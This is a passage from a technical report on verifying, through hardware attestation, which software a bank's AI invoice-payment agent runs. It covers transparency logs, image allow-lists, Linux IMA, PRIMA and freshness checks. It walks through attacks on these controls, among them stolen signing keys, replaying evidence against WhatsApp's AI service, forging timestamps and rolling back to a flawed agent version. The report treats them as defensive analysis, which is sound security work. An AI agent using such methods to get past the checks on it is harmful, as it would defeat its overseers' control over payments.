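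Outsiders also can't rebuild an image if its source code is secret. Akkus and Rimac propose running the build inside a TEE. Their system, CACTEE, records hashes of the build program, its inputs and its output, and signs them with a key covered by the TEE's attestation. A bank could then check that a known build process produced the image without seeing the source. The same method could certify how a model was trained, since training is usually too expensive to repeat. But the bank would be relying on one TEE to verify the contents of another, and Akkus and Rimac exclude physical and side-channel attacks from their threat model. The certificate also can't replace the source review, so a firm that won't show its code to the bank still has to show it to the auditor.

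### How a transparency log exposes a secret approval

A thief who stole the auditor's signing key could sign reference values for an altered invoice agent and send them only to this bank. The bank would see a valid signature, and the auditor and its other clients would notice nothing unusual.

A transparency log makes this kind of targeted attack visible. It is a public list that the operator can add entries to, but nobody can change or remove an entry without being detected. If the bank's verifier accepts only reference values that are in the log, the thief has to publish the false approval where the auditor can find it.

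Most such logs use a Merkle tree. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single value, the root, covers the whole log. For a log with eight entries, A to H, the operator can prove that C is included by supplying three values:

- the hash of D
- the combined hash of A and B
- the combined hash of E, F, G and H

The verifier combines the hashes in the proof with the hash of entry C and checks that the result equals the root hash, which the operator has signed. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 hashes. A similar proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order.

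The log protects the bank only if people watch it. The auditor has to check every new entry under its name and investigate any that it didn't make. Somebody also has to obtain and examine the images behind the entries, because a log doesn't guarantee that anyone has inspected the software, as the Trusted Computing Group notes. A dishonest operator could show the bank one log and everybody else another, so the bank and other observers have to compare the roots they receive.

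They also have to watch the right log. The WhatsApp app originally didn't check which of Meta's logs a proof came from (TOB-WAPI-20, high severity). An insider could have entered a malicious image in a test log that nobody monitored, and the app would have accepted its proof. Meta now gives each kind of file its own namespace, a labelled section of the log, and the app rejects a proof from the wrong one.

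Even an auditor who watches the log closely can detect a false approval only after it is published, and a payment can go through in seconds. The bank could refuse new reference values until they have been in the log for a day, which would give the auditor time to report a false one. The bank would then need a faster route for urgent security fixes, perhaps with a second signature.

### Apple's and Meta's published logs

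Apple's Private Cloud Compute service runs AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. In *Private Cloud Compute* (2024), Apple commits to recording the measurements of all code on the servers in a public, append-only log. A user's device encrypts its request only to servers whose attested measurements match a release in the log. To target one user with a special image, Apple would first have to publish that image's measurement.

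Apple also publishes the software images, within 90 days of the log entry or when the relevant update becomes available, whichever comes first. Researchers can match the images to the measurements, but they can't rebuild all of the software from source because Apple releases only part of the security-critical code.

Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) argues that hardware attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. A company that controls the keys could, in principle, sign a logged measurement for a server that runs different software.

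This objection has less force for the newer part of the service. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would run in Google's data centres, on Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Apple also keeps an append-only record of every Google machine in the service. It promised to publish all the software for inspection, but said the full protections would arrive gradually over the summer.

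Meta uses an outside company, Cloudflare, to keep its log. For each release, Meta archives the file, sends its digest to Cloudflare, and receives a signature confirming the entry. Meta then releases the file to eligible researchers, but may wait up to about 90 days if it contains security fixes that are still confidential.

Researchers can examine programs, revocation lists and the identities of approved servers. Models and system prompts stay private, but the log includes hashes of the prompts, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025). An outsider can see that a prompt has changed but can't see the new instructions. The invoice agent's auditor therefore has to read the prompt itself.

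Meta's log is also easier to falsify than a Merkle tree. Cloudflare signs a numbered series of entries, but nothing ties each entry to the one before it. Trail of Bits pointed out that if Cloudflare and Meta colluded, they could rewrite old entries (TOB-WAPI-27). Two researchers would have to compare every entry to notice. The auditors suggested linking the entries:

new log digest = hash(previous log digest, new entry)

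This resembles how a TPM extends a register. Two researchers with the same latest digest would know that their whole histories matched. Meta replied that an attack already requires two separate companies to cooperate and that later versions would add cryptographic verification. Its October 2026 document still describes a simple log without a Merkle tree.

### Who may write to the registry

An administrator at the software firm who is authorized to deploy software might use that access to install an altered kernel. If they can also edit the reference values, the altered kernel will pass verification. Spina and colleagues address this with a two-tier baseline. The platform vendor sets the values for the kernel, the operating system and the monitoring programs. The tenant (the customer renting the machine) sets the values for its own applications and can't override the vendor's.

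The verifier must reliably tell the two tiers apart. Spina and colleagues suggest separate signing keys or namespaces. If both tiers shared one key, a tenant could label its own kernel hash as the vendor's.

The two-tier baseline protects the platform from the tenant, but in the bank's case the tenant is the software firm. Under the draft's rules, the firm would set the reference values for its own agent and could approve a version with no account-number check. So the bank has to take the agent's reference values from the auditor. The firm can upload images and propose them for review, but it shouldn't be able to write to the list of approved images.

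A stolen key has different consequences depending on what it signs.

| Stolen key | What the thief can do | What can still protect the bank |
|---|---|---|
| The software firm's image-signing key | Present an altered agent as the firm's release | The allow-list, which doesn't contain the altered agent |
| The build service's key | Forge a build record | The auditor's own rebuild, if the build is reproducible |
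| The platform vendor's key | Approve a kernel that records false measurements | The vendor's monitoring of the log |
| The auditor's key | Approve an altered agent | The auditor's monitoring of the log, or a second required signature |
| The log operator's key | Show the bank a false log | Comparison with other people's copies of the root |

The first row assumes that the bank lists individual digests. If its policy accepts any image with the firm's signature, the thief needs only the firm's key. The auditor's key is the most valuable to a thief because, with it, the altered agent would pass on genuine hardware with a valid report. The bank can reduce this risk by requiring signatures from two people who keep their keys in separate hardware devices.

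If the signing key is stolen, the auditor has to revoke it and decide which earlier approvals remain valid. The log shows which approvals existed before the theft. The dates inside the signed files can't establish this, because the thief can write any date. The auditor can sign the earlier approvals again with a new key and review the rest. Without a log, the auditor would have to check every approval the old key signed, and the bank would have to refuse the invoice agent until the auditor had finished.

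## Where golden-image allow-lists fail, and the alternatives

A golden image is one that somebody has approved in advance and whose measurement is on the allow-list. Accepting only exact matches works well for one agent that rarely changes. This policy becomes harder to manage as the bank adds suppliers and they release updates. Researchers were already proposing alternatives in 2004.

### How the list grows

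Suppose the bank accepts four firmware versions, three kernels, six agent images and five models, in any combination. If each machine reports a single hash that covers everything, the bank needs a reference value for every combination:

4 × 3 × 6 × 5 = 360

If the machine reports a separate hash for each component, the bank needs only 4 + 3 + 6 + 5 = 18 values. A fourth kernel would add 120 values to the combined list but only one to the separate lists.

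The separate lists still accept all 360 combinations, including some that nobody has tested. If version 4.3 of the agent is safe only with the newest kernel, the bank has to add a rule that enforces this. A few such rules are easier to maintain than hundreds of hashes.

The manifest hash proposed earlier is a combined measurement, so a list of approved manifest hashes would grow in the same way. To avoid this, the machine can send the manifest with its evidence. The verifier hashes the manifest, confirms that the result matches the signed value, and checks each entry against a separate list.

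The verifier can't split up a launch measurement like this, because the hardware calculates one value for everything in the virtual machine's initial memory. *Kettle* (2026) describes a system for building software inside a TEE. The system's launch measurement covers the firmware, the kernel, the virtual machine image and the build program, so a verifier needs a new value for every release. Verifiers can recalculate each value from the published source or import a signed list from someone they trust. On AMD hardware, the number of virtual processors also changes the launch measurement, so offering the agent on machines with three different processor counts triples the list.

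Measurements can also be too fine-grained. *Design and Implementation of a TCG-based Integrity Measurement Architecture* (Sailer, Zhang and colleagues, 2004) discusses Terra, a system that hashed a virtual machine's disk block by block. A 4-gigabyte partition produced about 20 megabytes of hashes, and it was hard to tell what a changed block meant. A hash for each file is easier to interpret.

If the bank lists expected register values, a change in load order can make the same software fail the check. A machine boots in a fixed sequence, but its operating system then starts programs in an order that varies from day to day. Ten programs can load in 3,628,800 different orders, and each order leaves a different value in a TPM register. For software loaded after boot, the verifier therefore has to replay the event log and check each entry.

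Frequent updates add more versions. Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004) pointed out in *Semantic Remote Attestation* that users may install any subset of a program's patches, which causes an "exponential blowup" in the number of possible versions. Ten optional patches allow 1,024 combinations. The party checking the software always lags behind new versions, and users may put off security patches because a patched program would fail the check.

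Container images reduce this problem because a firm replaces the whole image instead of patching it, but the operating system underneath may still update itself. *PRA-TLS* (2026) cites experiments with Keylime, an open-source attestation system, in which unexpected operating system updates made healthy machines fail attestation. The software firm should turn off automatic updates in the agent's virtual machine and deliver fixes as new images, which the auditor can approve before they go live.

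### Approvals that outlast the software's safety

Suppose a researcher discovers that version 4.2 of the invoice agent skips the account-number check on invoices longer than 100 pages. The firm fixes this in version 4.3, but version 4.2 is still on the bank's list. An attacker who can deploy software on the firm's account starts version 4.2 on a genuine machine, obtains valid, fresh evidence, and submits a 101-page invoice.

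The attack resembles firmware rollback, except that an AMD chip's certificate shows the firmware version, while an image's hash doesn't show whether a newer release exists. The bank can deal with old images in three ways.

**Minimum version.** The auditor signs a record that links each image digest to a security version number, which goes up only when a release fixes a security flaw. The verifier refuses any image whose number is below the bank's minimum. The number has to come from the auditor's record because altered software could report any number. Raising the minimum excludes all releases below it at once, including forgotten ones.

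An approval with an expiry date lapses even if nobody notices a flaw in the image. But an image with a known flaw stays acceptable until that date, and a missed renewal can shut out an agent whose image has no flaw.

**Withdrawal.** Removing an approval works fastest, provided the verifier has the latest revocation list. Haldar and colleagues thought that consulting such a list at every attestation would be very inefficient, but for the bank it is only a lookup in a local file.

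Withdrawing a version from the allow-list can cause an outage if the firm hasn't finished deploying its replacement. Suppose the firm runs 40 copies of the agent and can replace ten an hour. If the auditor withdraws version 4.2 at 10:00, just as the firm starts replacing it, all 40 copies lose access at once and the last ones return at 14:00. If the auditor hasn't finished reviewing version 4.3, payments stop until it does.

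The safer order is to approve version 4.3, deploy it, and then withdraw version 4.2. An attacker can still use the flawed version until it is withdrawn, so the bank could limit that version's credentials to small payments. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the bank should withdraw version 4.2 first and accept the outage. When a release only adds features, the auditor should keep the previous version on the list for a while, in case the new one fails and the firm has to return to it.

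An update can also lock an agent out of its data. A TPM can *seal* a key so that it releases the key only to a machine with particular measurements. If version 4.2 sealed the key that decrypts the agent's saved memory, version 4.3 has different measurements and can't read that memory. In *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, Sadeghi and Stüble suggest letting the old version reseal its keys for the new one before the update. The old version should first require a certificate that the new one offers the same protection. Otherwise, the firm could use the update to pass the keys to unapproved software.

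### Scripts and code that the agent writes

Approving an interpreter, such as Python, doesn't cover the scripts it runs, because the kernel handles them only as data. Sailer and colleagues changed the bash shell to measure each script before running it. Starting a desktop computer then added 60 to 70 scripts and related files to the log. Other interpreters would need their own changes.

A correct hash for a program's usual configuration file doesn't prove that the program used that file. The Apache web server, for instance, accepts a command-line option that names a different one.

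Putting the agent's scripts in a read-only image, as recommended earlier, covers the scripts the firm wrote but not code that reaches the interpreter from a command line, a network connection or the model.

Suppose the invoice agent receives an invoice in an unfamiliar layout and writes a short program to extract the total. If the program is in Python, the kernel may record nothing new, in which case the machine passes attestation whatever the program does. If it is in compiled C, the kernel records an unknown hash, and a strict verifier refuses the machine until it restarts, because nobody can remove an entry from the log. Neither result shows whether the program was harmful.

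An agent that compiles many programs may also fill the log. Sailer and colleagues let administrators cap the log's length so that an attacker can't make it grow indefinitely. Past the cap, the kernel still extends the TPM register but doesn't save new entries, so the log no longer matches the register and attestation fails.

*PDRIMA* (2025) lists several later projects that extend the kernel's coverage, including one that measures text files and others that keep separate logs for containers. These produce more hashes, but the verifier still has no reference value for a program that the model has just written.

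The sandbox recommended earlier should therefore keep generated code away from the agent's own files and the connection to the bank, as well as the credential. The auditor then approves the sandbox instead of each program. The runtime treats the sandbox's output as untrusted and still checks the account number before it pays. If an agent can run arbitrary shell commands in the same container as its credential, the bank should refuse the image, even if its hash is on an allow-list.

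### Exposed versions and excluded suppliers

Exact matching requires the software firm to disclose exactly what it runs. Sadeghi and Stüble warned that anyone who receives or observes the evidence learns the machine's full configuration, which makes an attack easier to plan. An intruder who got into the verifier's records could search them for every agent that uses a library with a newly discovered flaw.

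The firm can limit this by encrypting the evidence so that only the verifier can read it. The verifier can then send only its result to the payment service. Spina and colleagues go further and put the program that appraises the measurements inside the agent's TEE or next to it. The raw evidence stays there, and only a signed result comes out. The bank then has to approve the appraising program too, because it no longer sees the evidence.

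Allow-lists can also shut out good software. Sadeghi and Stüble argued that, because nobody can evaluate every configuration, verifiers will approve only a few mainstream ones. They feared that large companies would use attestation to exclude Linux or OpenOffice, and noted that many banks already offered software for only one operating system. Determined customers can often get around this limit, but not if the bank demands signed proof of the approved configuration.

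The bank might do the same thing without meaning to. If it pays for reviews of agents from three large suppliers, a small firm with a safer agent can't get on the list. Publishing the criteria and accepting reviews from any qualified auditor would help, though the small firm would still have to pay for a review.

### Linux IMA: a list of files

The MITRE draft uses the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which Sailer and colleagues at IBM introduced in a 2004 paper, to check what a Linux machine loads. IMA continues the chain of measurements after boot, in a list that a TPM register protects.

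IMA attests the hashes of individual files, so the verifier can accept the same files in any order. The verifier's owner either decides which hashes to accept or relies on a third party to sign the acceptable ones.

The design also covers attempts to bypass the measurements. If a program tries to write directly to kernel memory, for example, the kernel extends the register with a random number and discards the number. The list then can't match the register, so the machine fails attestation until it restarts.

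In one experiment, the designers attacked their own test machine with a rootkit, which replaced the system's logging program. The measurement list then contained a second entry for that program, with a different hash. The rootkit couldn't remove the entry without causing a mismatch between the list and the value stored in the TPM.

The lists were short enough to be practical. A web server accumulated about 250 entries, and a desktop computer had 500 to 600 after a week. Recording a new file took about 5.4 milliseconds, mostly because the TPM was slow, plus the time to hash the file. At that rate, 500 files would take under three seconds, not counting the hashing. Over 99.9% of checks involved unchanged files that the kernel had already measured, and each of these checks took less than a tenth of a microsecond.

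IMA has been adopted much more widely than the other three proposals in this section. According to the Linux-IMA Wiki, it has been part of Linux since version 2.6.30. The kernel's documentation, *security/ima/policy* (2008), also describes "appraise" rules, which make a machine check files locally against expected values. These rules can stop an unapproved file from loading, whereas measurement alone would only record it.

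Turning IMA on is much easier than judging its output. Sassu, Ramunno and Lioy (2014), in *Practical Assessment of Biba Integrity for TCG-enabled Platforms*, observed that unknown measurements are frequent because the verifier has to account for every process on the machine. The Keylime experiments cited in *PRA-TLS* found five ways for attackers to evade detection by IMA. For the invoice agent, a small image with few programs, combined with local appraisal, should keep unknown measurements rare.

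### Semantic attestation: checking what the program does

The bank cares about the agent's version mainly because it wants every payment to go to an approved supplier. Haldar and colleagues proposed attesting this kind of behaviour directly. Their method uses a language virtual machine, such as Java's, which runs portable code and can inspect it or monitor its actions. This machine runs as a program inside the operating system, unlike the virtual machines that cloud companies rent out.

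The operating system first attests the language virtual machine and its standard libraries by hash. The remote party then sends the virtual machine a check to run on the application, and the virtual machine reports the result. Because the virtual machine certifies a property of the application rather than its hash, any version with that property can pass.

The researchers built two prototypes. One monitored a file-sharing program similar to Gnutella, in which a dishonest participant could flood a victim with traffic by sending false messages. It checked that each participant announced only its own network address and offered only files that it had. Sending 5,000 messages and receiving the replies took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds, with or without the check.

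The other prototype was for a project that uses volunteers' computers to search for large prime numbers. The server sent each computer a test of its speed and arithmetic accuracy, and could use the signed results to choose suitable work for it.

Neither prototype used trusted hardware, because the researchers had none, so a malicious operating system could have forged the results. They also had no standard language for describing checks, and few existing code-analysis methods tested properties relevant to a remote server. These gaps, along with the need to run everything in a special virtual machine, probably explain much of the limited adoption.

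The idea still suits the invoice agent's most important rule. The bank could supply a small program that runs inside the measured runtime, checks every payment request and blocks payments to any account that isn't on the customer's signed supplier list. The firm could then improve the agent's model or its invoice reader without a new approval for each change, as long as neither could bypass the program. The program wouldn't detect a false invoice that names a real supplier.

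*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related approach for agents on supercomputers. The system compares an agent's file access, network connections and tool calls with limits set for its task. In a test, checking these limits alone detected 75% of the attacks, and adding known attack patterns raised this to 100%.

### Property-based attestation: certifying what a configuration provides

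Sadeghi and Stüble's solution to the problems of disclosure and exclusion was to attest a property of a machine instead of its configuration. A property could be, for example, that the machine keeps its processes strictly separate. A trusted third party does the certifying:

1. The third party evaluates a configuration and signs a certificate that it provides the property.
2. The machine's TPM measures the configuration that is actually running.
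3. A trusted component confirms that the certificate covers this configuration and reports only the property to the relying party.

The trusted component could be an extended TPM or a small service on the machine, protected by a minimal operating system. The paper also outlines a version without this component, in which the machine would use a zero-knowledge proof to show the relying party that a valid certificate matches the TPM's measurements, without revealing the certificate or the measurements.

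The paper presents designs without a prototype or measurements, and some of the designs need new TPM functions. It also concedes that even companies that wanted such guarantees couldn't yet specify them formally. Someone still has to evaluate every configuration, but the certifier does it instead of the relying party.

Hiding the configuration also makes it harder to withdraw trust from a flawed version. If a flaw appears in version 4.2, a bank that sees only "checks account numbers" can't identify and exclude that version, so it depends on the certifier to revoke the certificate and on the machine not to use an old one. Sadeghi and Stüble considered short validity periods a simple but unsatisfying answer. *A Practical Property-based Bootstrap Architecture* (Korthaus, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2009) later proposed a defence against rollback to old versions that works even if the TPM's owner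 is dishonest.

The bank can get much of the benefit without the special cryptography. Its verifier still receives the exact hashes and can refuse an old version. It then looks up the auditor's certificate and reports to the payment service only that the agent checks account numbers. The payment service can apply one rule to every supplier's agent, and a new supplier can join by presenting a certificate from a qualified auditor.

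### PRIMA: attesting which programs can influence the agent

With plain IMA, an unlisted backup program makes the whole machine fail attestation, even if that program can't affect the agent. To avoid this, *PRIMA* (Jaeger, Sailer and Shankar, 2006) proposes attesting the paths along which data can flow between programs, as well as the hashes of the programs that matter.

PRIMA, the Policy-Reduced Integrity Measurement Architecture, uses SELinux, a Linux feature that enforces a central policy on what each program may read and write. A verifier can use this policy to graph the possible data flows. Data can flow from program A to program B if A can write a file that B can read.

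The machine measures the policy, the list of programs that the agent has to trust, and the code that runs under each of their labels. The verifier then checks two things:

- All the code in the trusted programs has an approved hash.
- Data from an untrusted program can enter a trusted one only through a filter, which is code that cleans up or rejects bad input.

For the invoice agent, the code that reads incoming invoices would be such a filter. A machine with an unknown backup program that can only read the agent's files could still pass under PRIMA, but would fail under IMA. If the policy let an untrusted program rewrite the agent's settings, the machine would fail under PRIMA, but would pass under IMA as long as every program on it had an approved hash.

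The relying party itself certifies the property by analysing the policy, though it may ask a third party whether the filters work. Jaeger and colleagues built a prototype on top of IMA and argued formally that its measurements were sufficient. They worked through example cases but reported no performance tests. The prototype didn't yet measure the list of trusted programs at start-up. SELinux policies also exceeded a megabyte, which made them impractical to send with every attestation, so the verifier would have to recognise a standard policy by its hash.

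Sassu and colleagues attributed PRIMA's difficulties to administrators having to find and remove every forbidden flow in a large policy. Their alternative, Enhanced IMA, records which programs actually exchanged data through files and leaves the analysis to the verifier. This approach is easier to install but misses data exchanged by other routes, such as shared memory.

A bank can already avoid most of this analysis by requiring the agent to run in a dedicated confidential virtual machine. The verifier then has to consider only the few programs inside that machine.

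### Exact matching or a trusted publisher

A simpler alternative is to accept any image that a trusted publisher has signed. The verifier then needs only the publisher's key instead of a long list of approved images, and it accepts a security fix as soon as the publisher signs it.

But a signature on an old image stays valid after someone finds a flaw in the image, so this rule needs a minimum version even more than an allow-list does. The publisher may also have signed test versions with safety checks turned off. And if the publisher is the software firm, the bank is trusting the party it wanted to check.

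A middle course is for the publisher to sign a short-lived list of the hashes it currently supports. The verifier still matches hashes exactly, but the publisher maintains the list and can drop an old version from the next edition. This suits components the bank can't realistically review, such as a kernel, if the publisher is independent of the software firm.

The right choice depends on what the agent can do and whom the bank distrusts.

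| Case | Recommended rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An outside firm's agent that can make payments | Exact match for each manifest entry against the auditor's list, with a minimum security version | The firm is one of the parties the bank distrusts |
| The firmware and kernel under that agent | The independent vendor's current signed list, with a minimum version | Fixes are urgent, and the bank can't review the code itself |
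| The bank's own internal agents | Any image signed by the bank's build service, above a minimum version | The bank already controls the source and the build |
| An outside agent that can only look up payment status | The firm's signature and a minimum version | A bad release could leak data but couldn't move money |
| An agent that writes and runs code | Exact match for the runtime and the sandbox, with no credential inside the sandbox | Nobody can approve the generated code in advance |
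| Agents from many small suppliers | Exact match in the verifier, with a property certificate from any qualified auditor | The payment service needs only one rule, and new suppliers can join |

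## Checking that the evidence is fresh

Evidence can come from a genuine platform, name an approved image and still be out of date. The machine may have switched to a different agent since signing it, or someone may have copied it and be presenting it from another computer. Presenting old, validly signed evidence as if it were current is a replay attack. Checking the signature doesn't detect this attack, because the signature on old evidence stays valid.

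### One stolen key, any number of connections

Before its launch, WhatsApp's private AI service was vulnerable to replay attacks, a flaw that Hess and colleagues rated high severity (TOB-WAPI-7). The service's virtual machine generated a key pair and put a hash of the public key in the caller-supplied field of an SEV-SNP report. It then put the public key and the report in a self-signed certificate. A connecting phone checked that the hash in the report matched the certificate's key. But the report contained neither a timestamp nor any value from the phone, so the same certificate worked for every phone, and anyone who had stolen the matching private key could reuse the certificate.

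The auditors described how Meta engineers who could change the network, but had no access to the protected servers, might have used this.

1. They buy an ordinary AMD server processor and boot the genuine WhatsApp image on it.
2. They attack the machine's memory with a malicious add-on memory device and read the private key.
3. They take the certificate and key into Meta's network and install a program, outside any TEE, on the route between the phones and the service.
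4. The program answers each phone with the stolen certificate, opens its own connection to the genuine service, and records the messages as it passes them on.

Attacks like the one in step 2 are often noisy or unreliable, and some side-channel attacks need millions of signatures, so they would be hard to repeat unnoticed against production servers. Without a freshness check, the attacker has to succeed only once, on a machine they choose. Trail of Bits point out that stolen session keys normally expose a single session, whereas here one success would have given the attacker a permanent backdoor.

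The fix uses the random bytes that the phone already sends when it opens a connection under TLS, the usual protocol for encrypting internet traffic. Meta's servers now include these bytes in the data that the processor signs, and the phone rejects any report that lacks the bytes it has just sent. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), the service now also creates a new key pair and certificate for every request.

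A second audit found a related problem. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) reported in *Security and Privacy Assessment* that the virtual machine replaced its key every five minutes but issued certificates valid for a year. A thief could have kept using a stolen key for that long. Meta cut the certificates' validity to ten minutes.

The shorter period probably helps less than it seems to. The virtual machine signed its own certificate, and in the design that Hess and colleagues examined, the processor's report covered only the public key. A thief who had the private key could have written a new certificate with later dates, attached the old report and signed the result. An expiry date limits a thief only if the hardware signs it. The phone's random value works as a fix because the hardware does sign that value.

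The bank can protect itself in the same way, by sending the invoice agent's machine a nonce and requiring the signed report to include it. This doesn't stop someone who has extracted the processor's signing key and can sign a report containing any nonce. It also doesn't stop a relay attack, in which a genuine machine returns a signed report with the nonce on another machine's behalf.

### Timestamps

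Birkholz and colleagues describe three ways for a verifier to learn when a machine produced its evidence. With timestamps, the machine reads its clock, adds the time to the evidence and signs both. The verifier subtracts that time from the time on its own clock and accepts the evidence if the difference is below a limit.

Timestamping the evidence takes only one message, and the verifier doesn't have to store anything beforehand. It suits machines that can send evidence but can't easily receive a challenge first. But the verifier has to trust the machine's clock and the method that synchronizes it with the verifier's own.

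Whoever sets the machine's clock can defeat the check. Suppose the cloud company controls the clock and has once read the agent's private key. While the approved agent is still running, the company steps the clock through every minute of the coming week and collects a signed report for each, 10,080 in all. It then shuts the agent down and presents each report at the minute shown on its timestamp, so every report looks new.

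### Nonces

With a nonce, only the verifier needs a clock. In the background-check model, the exchange runs as follows.

1. The agent asks the bank for a credential.
2. The verifier generates a nonce, records it with the time, and gives it to the bank, which sends it to the agent's machine.
3. The machine includes the nonce in its evidence and signs it.
4. The bank forwards the evidence. The verifier checks that the nonce matches, that it issued the nonce recently, and that nobody has used it before.

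The machine can't have signed the evidence before the verifier created the nonce, so the time since then is an upper limit on the evidence's age.

The passport model needs two nonces because the machine deals with the verifier and the bank at different times. The verifier's nonce shows that the evidence is fresh. When the machine later presents the attestation result, the bank sends its own nonce. The verifier has already signed the result, so the machine can't add the bank's nonce to it and has to sign that nonce separately, using a key that the verifier vouches for in the result. Both the verifier and the bank then have to keep track of their nonces, and the exchange takes an extra round trip.

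A nonce has to be unpredictable as well as new. If the verifier used consecutive numbers as nonces, an attacker who briefly controlled an approved agent could have it sign evidence for the next thousand numbers and submit that evidence later.

*Requesting a Freshness Nonce for Attestation Evidence in Certificate Signing Requests* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026) is an IETF draft that sets out rules for a device that sends attestation evidence when it asks a certificate authority for a certificate. The device first requests a nonce, which the authority either generates or obtains from a verifier. The authority can add an expiry time, which is 600 seconds in the draft's examples. The device then generates its key pair, produces evidence containing the nonce and sends the evidence with the certificate request.

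The draft allows nonces of 8 to 64 bytes, requires at least 64 bits of randomness, and forbids reuse. Sixty-four bits are enough to make guessing impractical. An attacker who has collected evidence for a million guessed nonces has about one chance in 18 trillion of matching the next one. Repeats are more likely. A bank that issued 200 random 64-bit nonces a second would have about a 39% chance of repeating one within eight months. With 32 random bytes, repeats are not a practical concern.

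The authority forwards the evidence without reading it, so it can't tell from the evidence which nonce to expect. The draft therefore requires the authority to link the nonce to the later request, for example by a shared transaction number. The bank has the same problem in the background-check model and has to tell the verifier which nonce belongs to which request. If a device has several attesting parts, such as a processor and a GPU, the main one can pass the nonce to the others.

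If the verifier stores nonces, anyone who can request them can also fill its memory by making repeated requests without ever sending evidence. Tschofenig and colleagues recommend short nonce lifetimes, a cap on outstanding nonces, rate limits and, where possible, tying each nonce to an identified requester.

They also mention a stateless cookie without giving details. In a common version, the verifier builds the nonce from the current time, some random bytes and a keyed hash of both, which only the verifier can compute. When the nonce comes back, the verifier recomputes the hash and reads the time from the nonce. It still has to remember used nonces until they expire, but only those that arrive in validly signed evidence, so a flood of requests without such evidence uses no storage.

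The time limit has to allow for slow attestation. A ten-second limit could reject every first request to a system like Omega, which may need about 26 seconds.

### Epoch identifiers

A bank with thousands of machines may not want a separate challenge for each. It can instead run a distributor that broadcasts a new identifier to all the machines and verifiers at regular intervals. Each machine puts the latest identifier in its evidence, and the verifier checks that it is current. Only the distributor needs a clock, and each verifier stores a few recent identifiers, however many machines it serves.

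Messages arrive at different times, so a verifier that accepted only the newest identifier would reject genuine evidence around each change. Birkholz and colleagues suggest accepting a window of recent identifiers, which must include more of them if delivery is slow or the intervals are short. The window also lets the verifier accept older evidence. Suppose the distributor sends an identifier every 60 seconds, delivery takes up to 5 seconds, and the verifier accepts the current identifier and the previous one. If a machine signs evidence as soon as an identifier is sent, the verifier will accept that evidence until two more identifiers have arrived, when it could be almost 125 seconds old.

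An attacker who can forge identifiers can keep everyone in the same interval indefinitely. Signing the identifiers prevents this. An attacker who blocks them for one machine usually causes only an outage, because that machine's evidence looks stale. Delaying new identifiers on their way to the verifier is more dangerous, because the verifier keeps accepting evidence from an earlier interval, although the machine may have been compromised since. Numbering the identifiers reveals missing or reordered ones, but Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't stop delay. The bank can reduce the risk by running the distributor next to the verifier, so that no outsider carries messages between them.

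Many machines share the same identifier, so it doesn't tie evidence to one exchange. Anyone who copies the evidence can present it again until the verifier stops accepting that identifier.

| | Timestamps | Nonces | Epoch identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages before the evidence | None | A challenge for each exchange | One broadcast for everybody |
| What the verifier stores | Nothing, or recently used evidence | Outstanding or used nonces | A few recent identifiers |
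| Clock that has to be right | The machine's and the verifier's | The verifier's | The distributor's |
| Main attack | Setting the machine's clock | Flooding the verifier with requests | Delaying the broadcasts |

### An old measurement under a new signature

All three methods show how recently the evidence was signed, but the measurement in it may be much older. Suppose the invoice agent's virtual machine started at 09:00 and the processor calculated the launch measurement then. A report signed at noon with the bank's newest nonce contains the same value. Tschofenig and colleagues state that the nonce makes the evidence fresh but not the claims inside it, whose meaning depends on the attestation technology.

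The launch measurement is older than the signature on it by design, and the bank only has to interpret it correctly. The report shows that the machine started from approved software at 09:00 and that the processor signed that measurement at noon. The risk is greater for a file. If the launcher hashed the system prompt at 09:00 and the runtime read the file again at 11:00, the hash may describe a prompt that the agent no longer uses. The launcher should measure the file again at each reload, or the image should make reloading impossible.

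The verifier can also limit the age of the measurement if the machine reports when it took the measurement. An appendix to RFC 9334 gives inequalities for each case, and the table restates them in plain words. "Measured" and "signed" are times on the machine's clock, "appraised" is when the verifier issues its result, and "used" is when the bank acts on that result.

| Check | With timestamps | With nonces |
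|---|---|---|
| Age of the evidence | appraised − signed < limit | appraised − nonce sent < limit |
| Age of the measurement | appraised − measured < limit | (appraised − nonce sent) + (signed − measured) < limit |
| Age of the result, background check | used − appraised < limit | used − nonce passed to machine < limit |
| Age of the result, passport | used − appraised < limit | (used − bank's nonce sent) + (presented − signed) < limit |
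| Expiry, background check | used < expiry time | used − evidence forwarded < lifetime |
| Expiry, passport | used < expiry time | used − bank's nonce sent < lifetime |

Nonces let the verifier limit the age of a measurement even if its clock disagrees with the machine's, because each subtraction uses only one party's clock. Timestamps can require subtracting one party's clock reading from the other's. Suppose the verifier appraises the evidence 4 seconds after sending its nonce, and the machine reports that it took the measurement 30 seconds after startup and signed the evidence at 10,830 seconds. The interval between measurement and signing is 10,800 seconds, so the measurement is at most 10,804 seconds old, or just over three hours. This works only if the verifier trusts the machine to report that interval correctly.

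The last inequality in the nonce column is unsafe by itself. Suppose the verifier signs a result at 12:00:04 with a lifetime of 300 seconds, and the machine keeps it for an hour. The bank sends its nonce at 13:00:00 and acts two seconds later. Two is less than 300, so the check passes, although the result expired at 12:05:04. To prevent this, the bank could add the time that the machine held the evidence, as the inequality for the result's age does, but it would have to trust the machine to report that time. It is simpler for the verifier to write an absolute expiry time into the result. The bank and the verifier both have reliable clocks, so the bank can check the expiry time without relying on the machine.

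Restarting the agent also limits the age of the launch measurement. Meta regularly reboots all the virtual machines in its service for this reason.

### Working out a maximum age

Suppose the bank relies on timestamps and wants to refuse evidence that is at least 60 seconds old. The machine's clock may be up to 5 seconds ahead of or behind the verifier's.

If the bank sets the limit at 60 seconds, it will accept some evidence that is too old. When the machine's clock is 5 seconds fast, evidence that is 64.9 seconds old appears to be 59.9 seconds old.

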